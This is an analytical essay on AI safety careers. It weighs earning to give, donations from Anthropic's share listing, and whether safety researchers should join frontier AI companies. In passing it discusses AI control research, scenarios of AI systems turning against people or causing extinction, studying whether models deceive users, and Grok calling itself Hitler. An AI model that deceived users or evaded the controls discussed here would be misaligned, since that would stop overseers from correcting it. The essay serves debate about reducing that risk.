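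Moving the biosecurity lead opens the same four places in AI safety. But if nobody can replace her, her old team breaks up, and its four juniors each drop from 3 units of work to 2. The two effects cancel out, so moving her is worthwhile only if a unit of AI safety work is worth more than a unit of biosecurity work. The example can't show whether it is, because it counts the two equally.

The people AI safety most needs may also be the ones whose loss would hurt other fields most. Recruiters can reduce that harm by looking for experienced managers in ordinary software companies, where their work does less to protect people. They can also train their own leads, but this takes years. A doctoral student who needs six years to become a good supervisor would be ready in 2032. She would be too late if AGI came in 2029, but could be very useful if it came in 2035.

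Kidd wants more people to start organisations as well. In *AI safety undervalues founders* he objects to an influential 2022 memo, which argued that rapid growth would dilute the field's quality and so opposed building a mass movement. He points out that frontier AI companies then doubled or tripled in size each year, apparently without worrying about dilution. Training programmes and incubators for AI safety arrived later than the field needed them, and still have less prestige than the research groups they helped to build. Kidd helps run one of these programmes, so he has an interest in people valuing them more.

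The comparison with companies is only partly convincing. A company that hires badly sees its products fail or its customers leave, but a safety group can publish unhelpful research for years before anyone can tell. The safety group therefore has more reason to fear dilution.

Kidd has a better answer to another objection, that the field has too few good ideas to occupy more people. He lists research areas that he thinks could absorb them, including AI control, interpretability and governance. He adds that if good ideas are the bottleneck, funders should back many projects in the hope that a few succeed. That would require more founders and enough experienced staff to run the new groups, and some of those staff would have to come from existing groups.

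### When donations grow faster than the workforce

The case for earning to give is strongest when a field has able people but no money to pay them. AI safety may soon have plenty of money and too few able people. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. KSL reported that Anthropic's seven founders had promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at that price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had put the same pledges at $37.8 billion in March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety recruiting, has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

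Staff have pledged shares too, and Anthropic has promised to match them, adding three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites estimates of these sums from the technology site TechCrunch.

| Source of money | Estimated value | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | The share price, and whether the founders keep their word |
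| Staff pledges | $23 billion | The share price, and whether staff make the gifts |
| Anthropic's matching shares | $53 billion | The same, since the match depends on the gifts |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | The share price, and further shares if the company's value rises enough |

The rows use different share prices, and some gifts may appear in more than one row, so adding the figures together would not give a reliable total. The founders can withdraw their promises, which are voluntary, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The share price is also unstable, having fallen from $111.50 at the opening on the first day to $82.78 by 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

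Not all of it will go to AI safety, either. The Public Benefit Fund is for research and activities that help AI benefit people, and its first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that staff would favour effective altruist causes and AI safety research. Even so, 5 per cent of the staff pledges, spread over ten years, would be $115 million a year. Matching that would take 1,150 people earning to give, each donating $100,000 a year.

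A simple model shows how such a rise in donations changes the value of a worker. Suppose a field's output is √(*M* × *L*), where *M* is money and *L* is the number of people able to use it well. If money quadruples and the number of people stays the same, an extra person adds twice as much as before and an extra dollar half as much. Someone whose work in the field used to do as much good as donating $100,000 a year would now have to donate $400,000 a year to match it. The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed about the worth of their hires would probably name higher sums now, even if the hires were no better.

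A rise in donations to AI safety mainly increases the value of recruiting people who can turn money into useful work, such as grantmakers, founders and research leads. Kumar Garg, president of the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The value of recruiting a beginner increases much less if nobody has time to supervise her. Rich AI safety groups could also use the money to outbid biosecurity institutes for senior staff, which would make the losses to other fields worse.

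Some of those fields will receive money from AI fortunes. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving increased its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work. Coefficient's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, put their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, can pass on a large donation with relatively few specialists, and in 2026 it secured investment to develop a supply chain for the mobile phones recipients need. In pandemic preparedness, money is a poorer substitute for lost staff if they were the people who knew how to spend it.

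Earning to give still makes sense in some circumstances. Jeff Kaufman, who leads a pandemic detection team, reasoned in December 2025 that a donor who expects much more money to arrive next year should give now, because the best opportunities will be funded once it arrives and a dollar does more good before then. Groups that planned around promises from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX have another reason to value money they already hold. After FTX collapsed in 2022, they lost grants they had expected, and its bankruptcy led to demands for the return of money already paid.

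Donors outside the AI companies can also support groups that company staff may avoid. Transformer said much Anthropic money was unlikely to reach PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Whatever Coefficient Giving's reasons, donations from someone in an unrelated job could do more for such a group than for one that Anthropic's staff already like.

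### Whether safety work could do more harm than good

Counting a recruit's safety work as a gain assumes the work reduces danger. In June 2026 Elias Schmied listed reasons to doubt this in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*. He was perhaps 60 per cent confident that AI safety work has so far done more good than harm, and said new arguments could easily change his mind.

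Many of his examples involve policy. Badly designed regulation could leave the world less safe, and political campaigns could turn people against AI safety. Rules could help an authoritarian government by concentrating AI in a few hands, or help terrorists by spreading it widely. Technical research can also affect policy. If researchers report that alignment looks manageable, for example, ministers may feel less need to restrain AI companies.

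Schmied also worried that some safety measures might wrong AI systems, if those systems turn out to have experiences and interests that matter morally. Strict control might make a humanlike system hostile to the people who impose it. And preventing AI from seizing power could leave that power to a human dictator, who might be worse than the AI.

Other items on the list apply directly to recruitment. Rapid growth and the wish to seem respectable could make the field less honest and its reasoning less careful. Weak research could give companies or the public a false sense of security. People trained for safety roles can also end up speeding up AI development. Schmied noted that AI safety activity had contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

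Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, was even less confident. In remarks that Schmied quoted, he put the odds that a person's work turns out to be good overall at "worse than 51/49", or closer to even. He still called AI safety a great cause and said he was excited to work in it. The two views are compatible if the possible benefits are larger than the possible harms.

The probability that a career does good is a poor guide to its value without some idea of how much good or harm it could do. Suppose a safety job has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its expected benefit is 2 units. If the possible harm is 20 units instead, the job does 2 units of harm in expectation. Even in the first case, a malaria researcher who reliably does 3 units of good in her present job should not leave it for the safety job.

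Commenters on Schmied's list also raised concerns about what other fields lose. Jamie Harris suggested that AI risks might prove easy to overcome, in which case AI safety would have drawn talent and money away from more valuable uses and delayed the benefits of AI. A user called titotal thought that AI specialists dominate the study of threats to humanity, which could leave a more pressing threat neglected. Schmied agreed with Harris that diverting talent and money was a factor, but thought it was probably not a major one, given AI's importance.

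His answer depends partly on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. On that view, as Schmied told Harris, a delay of a few years in getting useful technology hardly matters. Someone who gives more weight to people alive today has to count the patients who would die waiting for a treatment that AI could have helped develop, and also those who would die because a health researcher moved to AI safety.

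Defenders of recruitment have a reasonable reply to much of the list. Schmied's 60 per cent concerns everything the field has done so far, including its part in founding the AI companies. A person who joins in 2026 can't undo that, so her decision should depend on what she would add. She can choose work that seems less likely to backfire, such as securing a company's models against theft rather than lobbying for an untested law. A funder can be selective in the same way. The list gives them both reason to check particular jobs, but little reason to oppose recruitment for jobs that pass.

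Choosing carefully helps only with dangers that someone has thought of. In a debate with Schmied below the list, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that the effects people know about are a tiny, biased sample of all the effects their actions will have. He concluded that even if the known effects look good on balance, people can't safely assume that the rest are good too. Schmied thought people could still make reasonable guesses.

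For someone who cares mainly about the next few decades, staying in global health is safer than moving into AI safety, because randomised trials have shown that mosquito nets prevent child deaths, and no comparable evidence shows that alignment research has prevented an AI disaster. If DiGiovanni is right, staying is no safer for someone who cares mainly about the distant future, because saving lives now also has long-run effects that nobody can foresee.

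## The case for safety-minded people working at frontier AI companies

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy studying the risks of advanced AI, decided to join Anthropic in November 2025. He explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), where he also wrote that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has a "double-digit" probability (at least 10 per cent) of destroying humanity's entire future. He went anyway because he thought working there might be the best way for him to help, and he found this plausible enough to be worth testing.

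Most of the people quoted below work for the companies they defend. Carlsmith expected to hold Anthropic shares, and he showed his essay to the company's communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself.

### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith helps write the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. As AI systems do more of the world's work, such documents could affect a great many decisions. Only Anthropic trains Claude, so an outsider who publishes a proposal depends on the company to adopt it.

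Carlsmith himself raises the objection that most of the risk of AI killing or disempowering everyone may come from systems that ignore their instructions. Better instructions won't help with those. He gives this objection some weight, but he thinks an obedient system could also do terrible harm, as King Midas suffered from getting exactly what he asked for. The instructions may also matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. The job is worthwhile only if Anthropic can get its models to follow the instructions at least roughly, and if Carlsmith improves them in ways that the next candidate wouldn't.

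He then asks whether people worried about AI should work at Anthropic at all. He tentatively thinks the company's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. The benefits include work that a frontier AI company is unusually well placed to do, such as studying the newest models and publishing the results, setting an example for the industry, and supporting the right regulation. The harms are Anthropic's contributions to race dynamics, to acceleration and to the risky use of AI. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

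Carlsmith admits that this thought experiment can mislead, because without Anthropic, its staff would be doing something else. Some might have made OpenAI more careful or worked for regulators. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would badly damage its business. If he is right to be wary, the benefits have to come mainly from good actions that don't do such damage, and those benefits have to outweigh the company's harms.

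In Carlsmith's view, showing that Anthropic does more harm than good wouldn't settle whether he should work there, because the total effect of a company is different from the effect of adding one person to it. He accepts that a typical employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful one is usually harmful. A safety researcher can be an exception if her own work does enough good.

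Suppose the rest of a company's work does 2,000 units of harm, and a new safety researcher makes that work a thousandth more effective, perhaps by improving the company's reputation. She adds 2 units of harm. If her research does 5 units more good than her replacement's would have, her net effect is 3 units of good. If the rest of the company's work does 6,000 units of harm, she adds 6 units, and her net effect is 1 unit of harm. Carlsmith is right that a company's overall effect doesn't decide the question, but the more harm the company does, the more good her own work has to do to offset the harm she adds. Her net good also has to exceed what she could have done in another job.

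Another worry is that working for a harmful organisation might be wrong even when the results are good. Carlsmith answers this mostly with an intuition. He knows people doing safety work at AI companies, including Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic, and it seems to him that they are right to be there. He doesn't offer a full argument for this, and readers who think nobody should work at these companies are unlikely to share the intuition.

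Some people in AI safety want to concentrate on capability restraint, meaning slowing or halting frontier AI development, usually by agreement or law. They tend to think this work belongs outside the companies, which have strong reasons to resist it. Carlsmith supports restraint, but points out that most versions of it give researchers time to learn how to make AI safe, so someone has to do that research too. He adds that a company can promote restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger and backing regulation. His reply is convincing against the view that restraint is the only work worth doing. The case for doing the work inside a company also depends on whether the company will help to restrain itself.

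### Access to the models, and putting safeguards into them

Frontier AI companies often have new models months before anyone else can use them. They also have enormous computing power and detailed information about how they train their models and what customers do with them. An employee studying whether the next model will deceive its users can start earlier than an outside researcher, and can examine parts of the training process that outsiders never see.

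This is a good reason to join only if her research needs such access. A theorist working on how to define safe behaviour may not need it, and outside evaluators such as METR also test frontier models. She should ask which experiments she could run only as an employee. Her findings will also be useful only if the company publishes them or acts on them.

Someone also has to put safeguards into the models. Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in December 2025 that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in making AI systems safe on a technical level. Shah was hiring for his own team, so he has an interest in people believing this, but his account of the work helps explain why he believes it.

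A model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to competence in several languages. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly make the model worse at one of the others. Shah said his team usually knows what it wants to do but struggles to get it into the product without breaking something. It therefore needs more software engineers relative to machine-learning researchers than it did two years earlier. An outsider with a good idea relies on a team like his to adopt it. Shah said Redwood Research's work on AI control had probably helped Google DeepMind more than any other outside research, and his team had to apply it to Google's systems.

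Shah also said that the company can make only a few safety changes at a time because each takes so long. An extra engineer would help more if the cause is a shortage of engineers than if only a limited number of changes can go into a model before its release, in which case her changes would mostly displace her colleagues'. Shah wants more people who can carry out changes, which suggests that a lack of staff is at least part of the problem. A candidate could ask how many safety changes the team had ready for the last model and how many the company included.

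### How one company might improve the others

In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview that Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky described how a single company could reduce risk across the industry. Karnofsky, who had been at Anthropic for about six months, began by disclosing that he worked there and was married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Wiblin put the family's stake in the tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. At Anthropic's listing price in November 2026, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion on average, most of it pledged to charity.

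The marriage also makes Karnofsky's own choice a poor guide for other people. He said much of what a non-profit has to offer is its neutrality, and nobody would see him as neutral no matter where he worked. Someone without such ties would give up their neutrality by joining a company. He doesn't think everyone who cares about AI safety should work at Anthropic, and he said several outside organisations were doing amazing work.

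He is most excited about the chance to make safety measures cheap while working there. Staff can take a rough idea, find the many ways it fails in practice, and rework it until it costs the company very little. Rivals are then more likely to copy it. He compared this with campaigns that Open Philanthropy funded to get food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs. Companies agreed quickly because the change was cheap and protests were bad publicity. He estimated compliance at about 50 per cent, maybe more. Laws would have helped the hens more, but companies were far easier to persuade than legislators.

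The comparison works if companies can remove a large part of the danger with little sacrifice. Holding back a model for six months while rivals release theirs is a substantial sacrifice, and engineering can't change that. Karnofsky himself sees no way to reach a truly low level of risk unless government policy plays an important part, but he is content to improve the situation even if the risk stays above that level.

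He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. If the best researchers prefer to work for the most careful company, its rivals have to take more care or lose staff. With better staff, the careful company can also spend some of their time on safety and still keep up with its rivals. Karnofsky said that this had gone better at Anthropic than he had expected a few years earlier, but that it might not last. When Wiblin suggested that fiercer competition could force the company to put nearly all its resources into keeping up, Karnofsky called that "a very strong possibility".

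A race to the top requires enough sought-after researchers to care about safety more than about pay or an exciting project. They have to be able to tell which company is safer, and rivals have to find it easier to improve safety than to offer higher salaries or better publicity. Wiblin brought up xAI, which was apparently still hiring without trouble after an update led its Grok model to identify itself as Hitler. Karnofsky replied that even xAI had a published safety policy and took some precautions. But a company can publish a policy with very few people to carry it out, and MATS's contractor found almost no safety staff at xAI in 2026. The theory alone also doesn't show whether other companies have copied Anthropic's practices and kept to them.

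Wiblin doubted that one careful company would make much difference among several reckless ones. To see when it could, suppose four companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and some of them adopt a measure that halves their own risk.

| Companies that adopt the measure | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 18.5% |
| One | 16.4% |
| Three | 11.9% |
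| All four | 9.6% |

A company acting alone removes about 2 percentage points of risk, and most of the possible gain comes from others copying it. Karnofsky agreed that his argument depends on such copying. But the table may overstate the value of partial success for some dangers. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon can try every model until one provides it, so strong safeguards on three models offer little protection if a fourth is equally capable and has none.

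Karnofsky's answer was that the side with most of the resources usually wins. Police have to follow rules that criminals ignore, yet most countries don't become lawless. If the leading companies are fairly careful, their AI systems could detect and stop dangerous ones built by careless companies further behind. This requires the careful companies to stay ahead, their own systems to be trustworthy, and defending against an attack to be not much harder than carrying one out. He accepted that it would be a problem if the careless companies were level with them or ahead.

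Publishing evidence of AI's dangers can help even if rivals don't copy the company that does it. A company can see how its models behave in tests and in use by millions of people, and can tell governments what it finds. Karnofsky expects new evidence of danger to build more political will than further statements from worried people. This depends on the company releasing findings that could drive away customers or bring regulation, and on people believing them. Karnofsky could imagine the public taking a company seriously if it stopped work because its AI was unsafe, but he could also imagine people laughing at it and carrying on.

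A company's support for a law can influence politicians who want to know how it would affect business. Karnofsky declined to say whether Anthropic had pushed hard enough for regulation, but thought it was right not to campaign for licensing AI developers, because the campaign would have failed and damaged the company's credibility. Carlsmith thought he would plausibly have pushed harder than Anthropic did for some kinds of regulation. Their difference matters to anyone who joins a company in the hope of better laws, because the company has to use some of its influence to support rules that would constrain it.

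Most of this works only if Anthropic remains a leading developer, which its critics object to. Many of them think each developer would prefer to slow down but fears losing to the rest. Karnofsky disagrees, because he thinks many developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He said they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. Even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he would expect only a slight slowdown, because others would take over the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress, but thinks losing careful people would do more harm than the delay would do good.

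He conceded that such a walkout would have slowed AI more ten years ago, though he doubts anyone would have made much use of the extra time. His view of the present holds only if most other developers are as unconcerned as he says and the remaining researchers could do the work almost as well. The second condition is hard to reconcile with his claim that Anthropic keeps up with its rivals partly because concern for safety attracts better staff. If those people are good enough to give a company an advantage, their departure should slow the field noticeably. Both claims can be true only if the advantage is modest, perhaps a few months.

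### A few concerned staff at a careless company

Karnofsky suggested that of every ten talented people who care about safety, eight or nine should join the most responsible company they can find, and the other one or two could go where fewer people share their concerns. If most of the ten went to the worst companies, being careless would help a company recruit.

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines an AI company in a great hurry that says it cares about the dangers of AI but does little about them. Ten of its employees are seriously worried that its systems will turn against people. They have little influence over the company's leaders and can't risk annoying their colleagues, but the company lets them work as long as that is less trouble than firing them. Shlegeris thinks that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the danger, and he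 would like every major developer to have some employees like this. Outsiders could help by doing research that these employees can use, which is one aim of Redwood's work.

Shlegeris noted in a comment on his post that the argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, because many people there would already try to put reasonable safeguards in place. He usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills.

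A rule of thumb is that each doubling of a workforce brings the same benefit. By that rule, one more person at a careless company with ten safety staff would add about twelve times as much as one more at Anthropic, where Glass.ai counted 119, if both companies listened to their safety staff equally. They probably wouldn't, and if safety staff at the careless company had less than a twelfth of the influence of those at Anthropic, the extra person would do more good at Anthropic.

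Readers of *Ten people on the inside* doubted that the ten would have much influence. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3 per cent of the company's computing power. One commenter, drawing on experience at Google, thought 0.3 per cent more likely, though still enough for useful work. The commenter reasoned that ten people out of a thousand researchers would start from 1 per cent, and that the company would value their projects less than others. Another thought 3 per cent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, because that promise was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had at the time, spread over four years.

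The same commenter with experience of Google said that almost any useful change makes someone's work harder, so the ten would soon run out of changes they could make without a fight. Shlegeris agreed that at least some of them would need determination and political skill unusual among AI safety researchers. Other readers pointed out that the company might keep the ten away from its most dangerous projects, or stop hiring people like them because they cause trouble.

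According to Karnofsky, when safety staff leave, companies tend to move people from capabilities roles into safety roles because they want someone to do the work. A safety recruit who joins a careless company might therefore free one of its engineers to make its models more capable. She helps most if the company would otherwise have nobody who understood the danger, and if its leaders will let her act on what she sees. Karnofsky's impression was that people who went where they thought they were most needed felt worse about how it turned out than people who chose a company they admired.

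### What staff gain for later jobs

A job at a frontier AI company can also build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and reputation that make a person more effective in later jobs. Carlsmith expected to learn a great deal at Anthropic even if he didn't stay. He had written for years about how AI companies might make their systems safe, and he wanted to find out what he had missed in his plans.

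Neel Nanda's career shows how quickly someone can gain responsibility. He joined Google DeepMind to do his own research, but the leader of his safety team stepped down a few months later and Nanda gradually took over. "I kind of ended up running the DeepMind team by accident," he says in 80,000 Hours' *Neel Nanda on leading a Google DeepMind team at 26* (2025). He attributes much of his success to luck, and advises people to put themselves where good opportunities are likely to reach them. He also advises doctoral students to treat a doctorate as a way to gain skills, and to leave early if something better comes along. On that advice, a student with a good offer from a safety team need not finish her thesis first.

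Nanda has mentored about 50 junior researchers, seven of whom now work at major AI companies. AI safety is short of people who can supervise others, so a job that turned a capable researcher into a research lead this quickly would be valuable to the whole field. But his is a success story, and a company has far fewer team leaders than researchers.

Career capital is a good reason to join an AI company if the recruit will learn more there than elsewhere and will have time to use what she learns before AGI arrives. Because she may not have that time, her work there has to be worth doing even if she never does. She also has to be willing to leave a well-paid job when she could do more good somewhere else.

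### Whether Carlsmith concedes too much

Carlsmith also concedes that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or helping to cause it. He writes that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he describes the best available plan as getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem. He doesn't think medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. The only defensible reason he sees for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may build it anyway. In a wiser and better coordinated world, he says, nobody would allow Anthropic to try.

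One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called Carlsmith's essay "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" by someone who took the job anyway. The commenter found Carlsmith's replies much weaker than the concerns he had raised, and accused him of straining to defend a decision he knew was wrong. The commenter also said Carlsmith had ignored the obvious alternative of opposing the companies, which he could have done by working for an international treaty on AI as a lobbyist, diplomat or public speaker.

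Another reader replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the arguments differently. By the first commenter's count, 16 readers had marked the criticism as wrong and 3 had agreed with it, while 6 had disagreed with the essay itself and 3 had agreed. Another comment suggested that some readers objected more to the accusation of bad faith than to the rest of the criticism.

Carlsmith's concessions don't contradict his decision. Someone can think that no company should be building superintelligence and also that, while companies are building it, the world is safer with careful people among their staff. Most of his concessions are about how dangerous the companies are, which is also why he wants to influence them. His position holds only if others are likely to go ahead without Anthropic and his own work reduces the risk by more than his presence adds to it.

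The commenter's point about alternatives is harder to answer. Carlsmith said that much of his uncertainty was about what else he could be doing, and that if he left Anthropic, the most likely reason would be better work elsewhere. But he chose not to explain his thinking about those other options. He had already published influential research as an outsider, so he gave up more than most recruits would. He makes a reasonable case in his essay that taking the job was defensible, but without that comparison, readers can't tell whether it was the best use of his time.

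## The case against working at frontier AI companies

People who oppose working at frontier AI companies make several claims that are easy to confuse. Some say that a company such as Anthropic leaves the world worse off than if it had never existed. Some say that a safety researcher does harm by joining such a company. Others say only that she would do more good somewhere else.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. As Carlsmith argued, a safety researcher can do good at a harmful company. Suppose she does a net 3 units of good there and could do 7 at a government institute. She has picked the wrong job, but her work does more good than harm. If the institute has no vacancy and her other options are worse than her current job, then on these figures she has no reason to leave.

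After several software engineers asked whether to work at a frontier AI company, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum replied in 2025 that the answer was always no. The writer called helping with capabilities research one of the worst mistakes a person can make, but argued mainly that safety roles achieve too little. Remmelt Ellen went further in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), claiming that safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do harm in expectation. Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic for almost two years, doubted in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company has been good for the world.

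### Whether one more safety researcher changes the odds

The forum writer credits the companies with important research, including much of the world's interpretability work, but argues that no company has a workable method for aligning systems smarter than people, or is likely to find one before it builds them. In the writer's view, making a superintelligence that does what people want takes far more work than making one that merely functions. The companies spend most of their resources on making models more capable, and the writer thinks one more safety researcher would barely change that.

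Carlsmith also thinks nobody has an adequate plan, though he took a job at Anthropic. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, one of the organisations where the forum writer suggests working instead. In the essay Lifland was answering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

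Even if Lifland is right, an extra researcher may still be doing worthwhile work, since a tiny reduction in the chance of catastrophe would be very valuable. A single policy adviser would barely change the odds either. The forum writer therefore has to show that safety roles at the companies reduce the danger less than other jobs do, or that they increase it.

Confidentiality agreements may limit how much a safety researcher at a frontier AI company reduces AI risk, by stopping her from taking her best ideas outside the company. She is also unlikely to change the company's direction. According to the forum writer, she would have to gain a position of influence, resist adopting the company's outlook, push it to act against its financial interests, and survive the backlash for long enough to make a difference. The writer thinks people have already tried this and failed because of the incentives.

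The writer is more sympathetic to the idea that someone inside a company should be ready to warn the public, but doubts that a new recruit would be that person. Companies probably share their most sensitive information only with senior staff. An employee who speaks out will probably lose access afterwards, so she can do it only once and may wait too long for the right moment. The evidence that alarms her may also fail to persuade politicians.

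Ellen thinks whistleblowing could change his mind. If some safety staff exposed bad engineering practices, he would have some hope that their presence does more good than harm. He wants them to disclose practices such as training on copyrighted or illegal material, which would help people sue the companies. One commenter answered that there was nothing to expose, because everyone knew the companies were trying to build AGI and the models at the time could not threaten humanity. Ellen replied that waiting until models could do so would leave almost no margin for safety.

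The forum writer also rejects joining a company to learn, arguing that anyone a frontier AI company would hire can probably do good research elsewhere already, and that the companies offer few opportunities for direct mentoring. This is a reasonable answer to an experienced researcher, but it doesn't explain how someone like Nanda could have come to lead a large safety team so quickly outside these companies.

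For people who follow the advice, the writer mainly recommends policy and technical governance, at places such as the RAND Corporation (a large American research institute) or a government AI safety institute. Machine-learning researchers could try METR or Redwood Research. But such organisations are short of people to supervise newcomers, so they could not take everyone who turned down a company. Some of their research also needs people inside the companies to apply it, as Shah's team at Google DeepMind did with Redwood's work on AI control. The writer's answer, "always no", is too strong, though it may be right for many of the engineers who asked.

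### How safety research can strengthen a company's models

If safety research also makes models more powerful or easier to sell, a researcher can do harm while succeeding at her job. The forum writer's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. The method makes a model more likely to do what its users want, but it was also a breakthrough for selling chatbots.

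Other safety research has a similar problem. A test for dangerous abilities gives engineers a score they can try to raise. Interpretability may reveal ways to make a model more efficient. Scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI, depends on models that match or exceed human researchers. Ellen adds that a safety researcher who describes a dangerous ability to her colleagues may inspire one of them to build it.

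He also thinks safety researchers can't catch up, because they are looking for general ways to contain a model's behaviour while engineers keep making it larger and connecting it to more outside systems. The number of possible interactions between these systems grows faster than the number of systems. For example, going from 10 connected tools to 20 raises the number of pairs that might interact badly from 45 to 190.

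Engineers in other industries face this difficulty too, and Ellen points out that they usually begin by limiting what a machine is for and who may use it. When a commenter asked Ellen whether he would prefer the companies to have no safety staff, he said he would support anyone who worked on such limits, but he doesn't expect company leaders to allow it, since they want to sell general-purpose systems to everyone. So he objects only to safety roles that try to make an unrestricted system safe.

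Ellen warns that competition can also change the job after someone has accepted it. Managers can tell a safety researcher to work on a product, who must comply or risk dismissal. His only example is a third-hand rumour about Google DeepMind, which he says he could not confirm. A candidate can reduce this risk by asking how often team members have moved to product work and whether they could refuse.

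How much harm a safety recruit does by joining a company depends on what it would have done without her. A company has good commercial reasons to make its chatbot follow instructions, so it would probably pay for that work even if nobody on its staff worried about catastrophe. A recruit who does that work therefore adds little harm and little safety. Research with no commercial use does less to speed up AI, but the company has less reason to use it. The best safety roles are therefore those where the company would neglect the work without her but will act on her results. Ellen and the forum writer don't rule out such roles, though their arguments are a reason to think there may be few.

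### Lending the company a good reputation

Critics call safety work "safety-washing" when it makes a company look more responsible than it is. Ellen argues that safety teams help companies recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* compares Anthropic with the early OpenAI, which Samin thinks hired many talented people because it was a non-profit. He says Anthropic now attracts people from effective altruism by talking about safety, while lobbying against some of the regulation they would want.

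Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, accuses Anthropic of "tractability washing", or making the problem of safe AI look easier than it is. He accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). He thinks their sincerity makes the effect worse, because if people who understand the danger are willing to build AI, everyone else can feel justified in building it too.

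Some evidence suggests that a reputation for responsibility helps Anthropic hire. After Amodei clashed with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, one person told Reuters that Amodei could not back down without alienating employees and customers who had "flocked to Anthropic because of his stance", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater*. Karnofsky counts this appeal to recruits as a benefit because it could drive the race to the top he hopes for. Critics consider it a harm because many of the people it attracts go into capabilities roles. The critics have the better argument if most of these recruits would otherwise have stayed out of AI rather than worked for a less careful company.

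Safety staff don't always reassure people. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In her column *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Parmy Olson used his statement to argue that the company's position had become harder to justify. The public may have taken the warning more seriously because it came from an Anthropic employee, which is an advantage of having him there. Shapira could still answer that, by staying, Hubinger suggests to others that the work is acceptable.

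Ellen also objected to 80,000 Hours lending its reputation to the companies. Its job board listed roles such as prompt engineer and IT support at AI companies among jobs "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. After he complained privately, 80,000 Hours removed one software engineering job, which looked more like a capabilities role than it had in the original advert, but left up most of the listings he had objected to.

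When Ellen published his objections, 80,000 Hours replied that it disagreed with him about safety research. It thought working at a frontier AI company could be the best step for some of its readers, even in a role outside safety, and referred him to its guide, which discusses the disadvantages. Ellen pointed out that people could go from the job board to an application without reading the guide. He suggested putting a link to its advice on reducing harm above the button that leads to each advert. This would have been easy for 80,000 Hours to do and would have helped readers who didn't know about the dispute.

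Even with a warning, recommending a job at an AI company may lend the company some of 80,000 Hours' good reputation. Another commenter called this the "halo effect". The commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours agreed and, if so, whether the benefit of having safety-minded people inside the companies outweighed the harm. 80,000 Hours had not addressed this in its reply to Ellen.

The halo effect of 80,000 Hours recommending jobs at OpenAI probably matters most for recruitment, since few customers or legislators base their opinion of the company on a careers website. It mainly influences readers who want to do good and are deciding where to apply. 80,000 Hours intends them to take safety roles, but if they take IT or product jobs because the recommendation made the company seem admirable, 80,000 Hours has helped the company grow, and any safety work they do later has to make up for that.

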